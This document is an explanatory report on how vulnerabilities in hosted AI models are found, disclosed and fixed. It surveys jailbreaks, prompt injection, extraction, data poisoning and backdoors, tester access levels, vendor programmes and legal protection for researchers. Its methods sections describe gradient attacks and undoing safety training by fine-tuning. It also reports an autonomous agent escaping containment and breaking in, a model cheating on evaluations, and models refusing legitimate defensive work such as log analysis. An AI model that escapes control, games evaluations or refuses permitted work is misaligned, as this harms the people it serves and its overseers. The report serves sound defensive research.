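# Finding, reporting and fixing vulnerabilities in AI models when developers restrict access

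## How software flaws are disclosed, and what counts as a vulnerability in an AI model

Outside researchers regularly find ways to make AI models leak private data, follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, or give help that the developer meant to block. These weaknesses are vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that someone could exploit to cause harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers of the most capable models run most of these models on their own servers. Outsiders can send text to a model and read its reply, but they usually cannot inspect its workings, keep a copy of the version that failed or test a fix. The company also decides who may attack the model.

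Coordinated disclosure grew out of a related problem that software makers faced decades earlier. The person who finds a vulnerability tells the people who can fix it before telling the public, and waits to go public until it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. AI developers have adopted much of the practice's vocabulary and some of its rules.

### From finder to public notice

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. A shorter overview, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, distinguishes five roles. The finder discovers the vulnerability. The reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. The deployer, usually the user of a home computer or a company's IT department, installs the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in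 when the reporter and vendor are in conflict, or when the vulnerability affects too many vendors for one person to deal with.

| Phase | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finder | Notices the vulnerability |
| Reporting | Reporter | Writes it up and sends it to the vendor or a coordinator |
| Validation and prioritisation | Vendor, coordinator | Check that the report is accurate and rank it against others |
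| Remediation | Vendor, with the reporter and coordinator | The vendor writes a patch or workaround, the reporter confirms that it works, and the coordinator keeps several vendors in step |
| Public awareness | Any of these parties | Publish an advisory that describes the vulnerability and the remedy |
| Deployment | Deployer | Installs the fix |

A patch protects users only after it is installed, and it may have to pass through several companies first. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, the Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, described an "upstream patch gap", in which a chip maker has a fix ready but the manufacturers that use the chip have not yet included it in their own updates. With an online service, the company that supplies the software also runs it on its own machines, so a fix reaches every user as soon as it goes live. Most of the leading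 AI models are provided this way.

An embargo is the period in which the parties keep a reported vulnerability from the public. It gives the vendor time to fix the vulnerability, but CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely with every added party and every added week, and that other people can find the same vulnerability. Evidence that attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability is a strong reason to publish sooner.

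### Why deadlines replaced secrecy

In the early years of computer networks, a researcher who found a bug reported it privately to the vendor and waited for a fix. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that CERT at first published nothing until a fix existed, so vendors had no reason to hurry. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years.

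Frustration with this produced the full-disclosure movement, whose members posted their findings to mailing lists such as Bugtraq. A defence of the practice published by USENIX (1999), the computing association, defined it as spreading information about vulnerabilities so that defenders could act. The definition did not include publishing ready-made attack tools or embarrassing vendors. Opponents had predicted chaos, and although the internet had not collapsed, the objection persisted. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that had appeared after researchers showed how the underlying vulnerabilities worked.

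Schneier granted that publication helps attackers, but he was concerned with the total danger over the life of a vulnerability. Plotted over time, the danger rises as more people learn of the vulnerability, jumps when someone releases a tool that novices can run, and falls after a patch, though never to zero because many machines stay unpatched. The area under this curve is the "window of exposure". Advocates of secrecy try to reduce it by keeping the danger low, and advocates of publication by shortening the time the danger lasts. Schneier thought the record favoured publication, since vendors had dismissed vague warnings as theoretical and attackers had often known of a vulnerability long before the researcher who announced it.

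The compromise was to tell vendors about a flaw first and publish it after a fixed period. By 2001 CERT gave vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30 days of secrecy. In a later essay, Schneier called advance notice a good idea that works only while the threat of full publication remains. The harm from a vulnerability falls mostly on users, so a vendor treats it as a public-relations problem and acts when publicity would hurt the company.

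For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set the timing of disclosure. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team adopted a fixed limit of 90 days. Under the current version, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor ships a patch within the limit, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless the vendor can deliver one within a further 14 days. The limit is seven days for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it names the vendor and product about a week after each report but withholds the technical details.

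By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 vulnerabilities counted by Google Project Zero before its deadline ran out. This is good evidence that a large company's researchers can get prompt repairs by setting a deadline. It is weaker evidence about anyone else's reports, because Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that carry no deadline. The team also argues that publishing the few unfixed vulnerabilities does little harm, because a typical report describes one part of a longer attack, and anyone able to build the rest could have found another way in. That argument depends on how much work it takes to turn the published report into a usable attack.

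AI has since led some to question the 90-day limit itself. The limit assumed, among other things, that the finder was probably the only person to have spotted the bug. The security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks this no longer holds because language models find bugs quickly and turn patches into attacks within minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anthropic, which uses its models to search other people's software for vulnerabilities, is shortening its own limits. For vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default of 30 days for critical and high-severity findings and 45 days for the rest. Fixes may not keep pace. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about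 one in eight.

### Identifiers, scores, rewards and legal promises

A software vulnerability that becomes public usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that people know they mean the same bug. Many vulnerabilities also get a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. For instance, CVE-2026-45659, a vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, has a score of 8.8, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). The American non-profit MITRE was long central to the CVE system, but the same issue of the newsletter reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency now also appoints organisations that issue CVE numbers. An earlier issue described a proposed US law that would place the CVE programme inside CISA, after a scare over the programme's funding in 2025.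 In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a separate five-level scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports within its stated scope. Anthropic runs one through the platform HackerOne. Its rules of May 2026 require a working demonstration and reward only the first of several duplicate reports. They also contain a safe harbor, which usually means a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Anthropic's version is narrower. It rules out legal action but makes no promise about the researcher's account, and Anthropic alone judges whether the researcher acted in good faith.

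### The parts of a deployed model

A product such as ChatGPT or Claude combines a model with the software around it. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text. Developers first set the weights by pre-training on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, which gives the model its knowledge and abilities. Safety training then adjusts the weights, partly using human ratings of answers, so that the model declines certain requests. The model can retain the abilities needed to fulfill those requests, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists attacks intended to make them usable again.

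When someone uses the product, the developer's software places a system prompt before the user's text, with standing instructions such as that the model is a financial assistant and should be brief. A safeguard classifier, a separate and smaller model, may check the request and the answer and block those it classifies as harmful. It sometimes blocks harmless requests, and these errors are called false positives. Some products pass a blocked request to a fallback model, a weaker one that answers instead. The model may also have tools for searching the web, reading documents or running code. If it works through a task by itself, using the result of each step in the next, it is called an agent. The outermost part is the interface, which consists of the website, the accounts, and the API through which other companies' programs send requests.

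A researcher with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and see outputs. One with white-box access can also inspect and alter the model's weights and internal computations. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading its weights and running it themselves.

Testers often call their work red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most red-teaming examines only the model and neglects the product, users and organisation around it. This matters to anyone reporting a flaw, because the same bad output can originate in different parts of the system.

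### Where each kind of vulnerability sits

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who prompts a model in a way that gets past its safeguards. The target may be the safety training, the system prompt, the classifiers or all three. NIST describes two ways to get past safety training. A prompt can exploit the conflict between the model's tendency to follow instructions and its training to refuse, or it can put the request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training never covered. Some jailbreaks produce only a single forbidden answer, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Some techniques also work on other models.

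In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against its user's interest. NIST traces the weakness to a basic property of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a command. The damage depends on the tools the model can use. An assistant that only summarises pages might produce a false summary, whereas an agent with access to a mailbox could send the user's emails to the attacker.

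Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, reserves it for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. He uses "jailbreaks" for attacks on the safety filters of the model itself. His definition appears in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. NIST also uses "prompt injection" when the user overrides the system prompt, which it calls "direct", and it calls the hidden-instruction attack "indirect".

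Extraction attacks try to recover information the developer wants to keep private, such as passages of the training data, the system prompt or the model's parameters. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, gives an example of parameter extraction in its sample report. An attacker with only black-box access combined API features that looked harmless on their own and recovered the complete final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

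Attackers can poison a model's training data before the model is built. Developers collect text from web addresses that they do not control, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace the content. Poisoning a relatively small share of the data can be enough. The result may be a backdoor, a word or phrase that works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it. A researcher who stumbles on a backdoor sees only the model's odd behaviour and not the dataset that caused it, which the developer holds.

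The rest are ordinary software bugs in the code around the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers misconfigured servers, SQL injection and ways for a user to gain unauthorized privileges. It excludes adversarial testing of the models.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

The terms for reporting faults in AI systems also cover faults that involve no attacker. Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw", the broadest category, as a condition or behaviour that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. An "incident" is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers favour "hazard" and security professionals favour "vulnerability".

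The form separates vulnerabilities from other flaws more clearly. It sorts reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, based on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. In practice, a flaw that has not yet caused harm is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it, and a hazard otherwise. A further question covers child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of it may be a crime, and the form directs people reporting it to specialised authorities.

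Suppose a model rates the same CV lower when it carries a woman's name. This flaw is a hazard even though nobody has attacked the model, and it becomes an incident once an employer relies on the rating. One transcript is weak evidence, since the model may answer differently next time. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports of flaws in a model's outputs include statistics on how often the bad output appears. Many bounty programmes exclude bias, so the report goes to a developer's feedback channel or a public collection such as the AI Incident Database.

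A prompt that gets a model to give dangerous biological advice is a vulnerability, because a malicious user could repeat it. The main bounty programmes still exclude such prompts. Anthropic limits its programme to infrastructure and code and asks people to report jailbreaks to a separate email address. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that excludes jailbreaks, but it also runs private campaigns on particular harms. One of these pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biological safeguards.

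Where to report a data leak to OpenAI depends on its cause. A server error that lets one customer open another's conversations is a conventional security bug, and OpenAI sends reports of unauthorised access to its older security bounty. If a malicious web page makes a user's agent send out the same conversations, the report belongs in the safety bounty, which requires the attack to work at least half the time.

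## What researchers can test at each level of access

An outsider who sees ChatGPT leak a conversation can rarely tell from the chat window whether a server error or a malicious web page caused it. Finding the cause requires more access to the system, which the developer may not offer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts the kinds of access an outsider can have and matches each to the tests it allows. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added another kind by giving selected customers versions of their models with fewer safeguards.

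### From the chat window to the training data

In a public chat, a tester types prompts and reads the replies, which is enough to find many jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues count prompts written by people among the most effective attacks on language models. The tester uses the same product as customers, with its system prompt, tools and filters in place, but cannot examine those parts separately. A refusal may come from the model or from a classifier, and an answer may come from a different model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries to Fable 5 on some topics, so a tester who asks Fable 5 about those topics is testing Opus 4.8.

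A tester's program can send thousands of requests through the API, which makes rare failures easier to find. If a model gives a forbidden answer to a certain prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, the chance is 2% after 20 tries and 95% after 3,000. A program can also improve an attack by trial and error, making many variants of a prompt, keeping those that come closest to working and varying them again. But it can't try every possible input, and a backdoor may activate only when a prompt contains a phrase that no tester would think to try. API testers can also miss flaws in the chat product, because their requests bypass its system prompt and tools.

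Some APIs return output probabilities as well as text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If a new wording raises the chance that the model complies from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the replies will look the same because the model will still refuse almost every time. A search program with access to the probabilities can detect the improvement and build on it. Casper and colleagues call this grey-box access because the tester sees a little of the model's inner workings. The tester still cannot see why the probabilities change, or whether a separate classifier would have blocked the answer.

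Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Testers can therefore use fine-tuning to find abilities that a model still has but normally refuses to use. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through its API without releasing the weights, so an attacker could also have used it to undo the model's safety training. Where the public cannot fine-tune a model, the test mainly shows what could happen if the weights leaked. Failing to find an ability this way is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, because fine-tuning depends on settings that a developer may take weeks or months to get right.

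Testing a version of the model with safeguards removed shows its abilities more directly, including what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. Testers still need the ordinary version to find holes in the removed safeguards. With both versions, they can tell whether a refusal came from the model or from the filters around it. Both versions remain black boxes, so backdoors are as hard to find as with the ordinary version alone.

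Access to the weights allows much stronger attacks, because the tester can calculate gradients. The tester defines a score for how close an input brings the model to a chosen failure. The gradient of that score is the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest. Someone with the weights can compute the gradient exactly, while a black-box attacker has to estimate it from many queries. With an image, the attacker can nudge every pixel along the gradient. Text changes only by whole tokens, so attackers use the gradient to pick promising replacements and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and people testing in ordinary language would probably never find them.

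With the weights, a tester can also alter the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) directly, without going through the prompt. Casper and colleagues expect some backdoors to be easier to trigger this way. Testers can read the activations too. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Without the weights, the auditor can only compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users. With the weights, the auditor can check whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from the activations. If it can't, that is better evidence that the model will not tailor its answers, though the methods are still imperfect. Testers can't learn about the filters and other software in the finished product from the weights alone.

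Documents about training can show where a flaw came from. They include the training data, the code, the methods and the results of the developer's own tests. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The data can also reveal poisoning, and internal test results let outsiders concentrate on what the developer did not check. Without these documents, a tester may trust a good score that resulted from test questions appearing in the training data. Testers still need access to the model itself to try out attacks.

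### The argument over deeper access

Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outsiders auditing the leading models for risks had worked with black-box access and limited documents, such as the short summaries called model cards. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. The results also depend on which prompts the auditors choose. A developer who knows the test in advance can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. When auditors find a failure, black-box access gives them little information about how to correct it beyond training on the bad examples, which may not address the cause. A weak audit can do harm if it gives regulators and the public unwarranted confidence.

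Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should always state what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires both the model's weights and its documentation. Their point that a finite number of queries can't rule out every failure is hard to dispute, but access to the weights only partly solves this problem. Someone who fully understood a model's computations could in principle rule out certain failures, but the thorough analyses the paper cites cover only simple tasks, and it describes extending them as an open challenge. Its stronger argument is that, in practice, testers with the weights have more methods of attack and can trace a failure to its source.

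*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because this access provides evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any internal design and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong for a model on a company's server, because the company can change the model the next day. But black-box tests of a product can reveal protections that tests of the bare weights would miss. For example, a prompt that defeats the bare model may fail against the product because a classifier blocks it.

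Developers object mainly that outsiders could leak the weights, which would give away trade secrets and might let others misuse the model. Hosting auditors also costs money. Casper and colleagues suspect other motives too, since an inspection could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. They also note that Google, while lobbying the EU over its AI law in 2021, called input and output testing a better check than access to source code, a claim they consider unsubstantiated.

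They propose several compromises that keep the weights on the developer's servers:

- **A research API.** Auditors run white-box tests remotely but cannot copy the weights.
- **A mock model.** Auditors develop their tests on a stand-in for the model and its data, and the developer then runs the tests on the real ones.
- **A secure room.** Auditors work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors visit nuclear sites.
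- **Legal duties.** Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

A research API is hard to secure because some calculations that combine weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the model, even though sharing a few of the weights may be harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request. They argue that these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly the level that employees already pose. That seems plausible for a small number of auditors under contract, but less plausible for the much larger number of independent people who report vulnerabilities, since few of them could be hosted or bound by contract. Developers also have little reason to adopt these measures without a legal requirement.

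### Who gets what in late 2026

The schemes Anthropic and OpenAI have built for cybersecurity keep the model's internals closed and vary what the model will do depending on who is asking.

Anthropic offers one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the form for all users, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

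About 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing and later extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised that further rounds would give priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, in the US and overseas. After the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June, Fable 5 returned to everyone on 1 July, but Mythos 5 initially returned only to vetted American organisations, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026).

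On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Each includes Mythos 5.1 and later models, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and existing Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters apply as individuals and can get only the Defense tier. Applicants must verify their identity, describe their security work, attest to certain security controls and have a paid plan or a billed account.

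Some companies can use Mythos without joining. Since August, Anthropic has run it inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that the product was then in public beta for Claude Enterprise customers. Claude Security helps companies find bugs in their own software but is of little use for testing Mythos itself.

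OpenAI aimed to give more people access from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and limited partnerships for organisations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In April it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on security work.

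By August, OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, had two tiers called Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the higher tier came with a more advanced model. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

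OpenAI's newest security model is harder to get. OpenAI introduced it on 5 November, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, as a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. It went first to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do if misused, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). An organisation needs Red access, a further approval, single sign-on and multi-factor login, according to *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) from the software directory TrustList.

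When OpenAI launched Trusted Access, it still barred approved users from data exfiltration, malware creation and destructive or unauthorised testing. Help Net Security reported that the more permissive models may also come with restrictions for customers who ask OpenAI to keep no record of their data, or who reach a model through another company's platform. OpenAI can see less of what those customers do. A researcher who wants to keep an unreported vulnerability off OpenAI's servers may therefore have trouble getting full access.

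These schemes are mainly for people who secure other software. A member can ask GPT-6 Cyber to look for a vulnerability in a web server, but can't see the model's internal workings because it takes in text and images and returns text. OpenAI gave government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so that they could evaluate the model's own cyber capabilities and safeguards.

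Academics have had fewer access options. OpenAI earlier ran a Red-Teaming Network and a Preparedness Challenge for outside researchers, but Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as was publicly known, such programmes offered no white-box access. OpenAI's cybersecurity grants provide $10 million in API credits and favour teams with a record of fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Researchers can use the credits to run more queries and may find more jailbreaks, but they won't learn why any of them works.

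### When safeguards refuse security work

Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Its classifiers are meant to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow "benign" ones, such as fixing known vulnerabilities. The other two categories are high-risk and low-risk dual use. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, red-teaming, bug bounties and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability). Many security professionals do this work routinely, but Anthropic said it expected to block it until it could better limit access to known good actors. Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as a "safety margin" against harmful requests that look similar.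 It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives.

In July 2026, leading American models declined to help Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, analyse an attack on its systems because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). An autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology had escaped containment and broken in. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's list classes log analysis and incident response as benign uses, so a refusal of this kind would be a mistake by Anthropic's own standard.

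Other security professionals complained publicly the same month. Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even inside the vetted programmes, according to Begeek. He thought this was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained that defenders need to try exploiting a suspected bug to find out whether it is reachable in practice or depends on a rare configuration. A vetted user might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*. An employee of a smartphone-component maker outside Anthropic's programme said the model became almost useless once it recognised a security task.

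Researchers had reasons besides refusals to avoid cloud models. Paolo Stagno, technical chief of Crowdfense, called the vetted programmes infantilising, but he was also worried about secrecy, which looser safeguards would not fix. His team uses the leading cloud models to work out how software functions, but keeps its vulnerability research on local models so that a valuable finding cannot leak or end up in later training data. Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher, objected to large private companies deciding alone what security work is acceptable.

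These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Anthropic said that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average at the launch of Fable 5. That average covers all kinds of users, and the rate is probably much higher for someone who works on exploits all day. The problem also affects people who aren't writing exploits. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked in April after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for interesting patterns in some new configuration options. Cisco's security research group, Talos, advises organisations to measure how often their models refuse, which would provide some of the data needed to tell how common the problem is.

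When asked whether its safeguards hindered security work, OpenAI pointed to a blog post saying that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme. Anthropic did not immediately respond, AsiaOne reported. According to Antipov, Anthropic has said vetted access is meant to block ransomware and mass data theft without cutting researchers off from dual-use abilities. Attackers do pose as defenders, and in some recent breaches they tricked models into treating their work as legitimate. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wanted developers to keep their safeguards but match a model's abilities to the user. Anthropic's October tiers move in that direction, but they are less helpful to a defender who needs help during an attack and has not already applied.

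### What open weights allow

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can use every technique that depends on the weights, such as computing gradients and fine-tuning, without asking permission. The developer can't end this access by closing an account. The researcher can also keep the exact version that failed, and can test an unreported vulnerability without sending it to another company's server.

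Several outside groups can also test the same model independently. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, a later Zhipu model, on 17 September. Anthropic published its own twelve days later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3. In October the security firm Irregular also evaluated the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks and sometimes broke its instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

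Attackers have the same freedom, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, much as Mythos Preview could five months earlier, and that its release significantly strengthened malicious actors, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Restricting a model can still give defenders a head start. Anthropic credits the early, limited release of Mythos Preview with helping defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that progress in open-weight models undercuts the case for restricting Mythos.

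Open weights can also help researchers find flaws in closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open-weight model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. Such attacks don't always transfer, so researchers still have to check each one on the closed model. Most security teams also can't realistically run the largest models in-house because of the cost, as Cisco Talos points out. Open weights don't come with the training data by default, so researchers may not be able to find the source of a backdoor.

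## Terms of service, the law and protection for researchers

A researcher can attack an open-weight model on their own computer, but to test a hosted model they must open an account and accept the developer's terms of service. Those terms include a usage policy that forbids certain requests and outputs, often the ones a safety researcher wants to test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the published research on jailbreaks and similar flaws.

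Suppose a researcher pays for an ordinary account, jailbreaks a chatbot without asking permission or joining a bounty programme, and plans to publish the result. The company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. It might also sue under the laws against hacking and against breaking copy protection, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges under both.

### Closed accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check what the researchers did or why the companies suspended their accounts.

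The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, made his own case public. Midjourney banned him after he reported that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". It then banned two more accounts that he opened to finish the project, and kept his subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues wrote that the company gave no warning or justification. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten a permanent ban or legal action against users who try to violate other people's intellectual property. It wrote that if an infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

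The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) also describes researchers who compared jailbreaks across chatbots. They left Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. They did not report any trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Longpre and colleagues likewise described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

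A ban can stop all of a researcher's work on a model, since it may all depend on the same account. Some companies also block the person's email address and credit card. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder attacks to avoid trouble, or shared findings only with close contacts. These were informal conversations with people who had chosen to do the work anyway, so they cannot show how many others gave up. Longpre and colleagues looked at seven companies and found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

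A developer seems more likely to ban a researcher than to sue for breach of contract. In a lawsuit it could usually recover only the loss that the breach caused, and a few jailbreak prompts cost it very little. Closing an account is quick and doesn't require going to court.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows criminal charges and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The researcher in the example has a valid account but uses it in a forbidden way, and for years it was unclear whether that could be a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law, ruling that a person exceeds their access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them, not by misusing parts they are allowed to enter.

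In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for charges under the policy. Prosecutors should focus on people who had no permission to use the computer at all, or who knowingly entered a part of it that was closed to them, such as another user's email.

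On this reading, sending jailbreak prompts through an ordinary account should not lead to federal charges. The researcher's position is weaker if they keep going after the model starts to reveal other customers' conversations. It may also be weaker if they open a new account after a ban, because they then know that the company has withdrawn its permission.

The policy protects research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne has asked the department to extend the policy to AI research, as Cohen and Sherrets wrote in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation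 and Flaw Disclosure*. The department can also replace the policy, as it replaced its 2014 policy.

The policy does not stop a company from suing under the same Act, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued for dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's probing of its model was hacking.

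### Copyright law and the exemption that failed

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research. In 2023 a petitioner requested another for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters, including HackerOne and a group of academics, wanted it to cover research into other harmful outputs as well.

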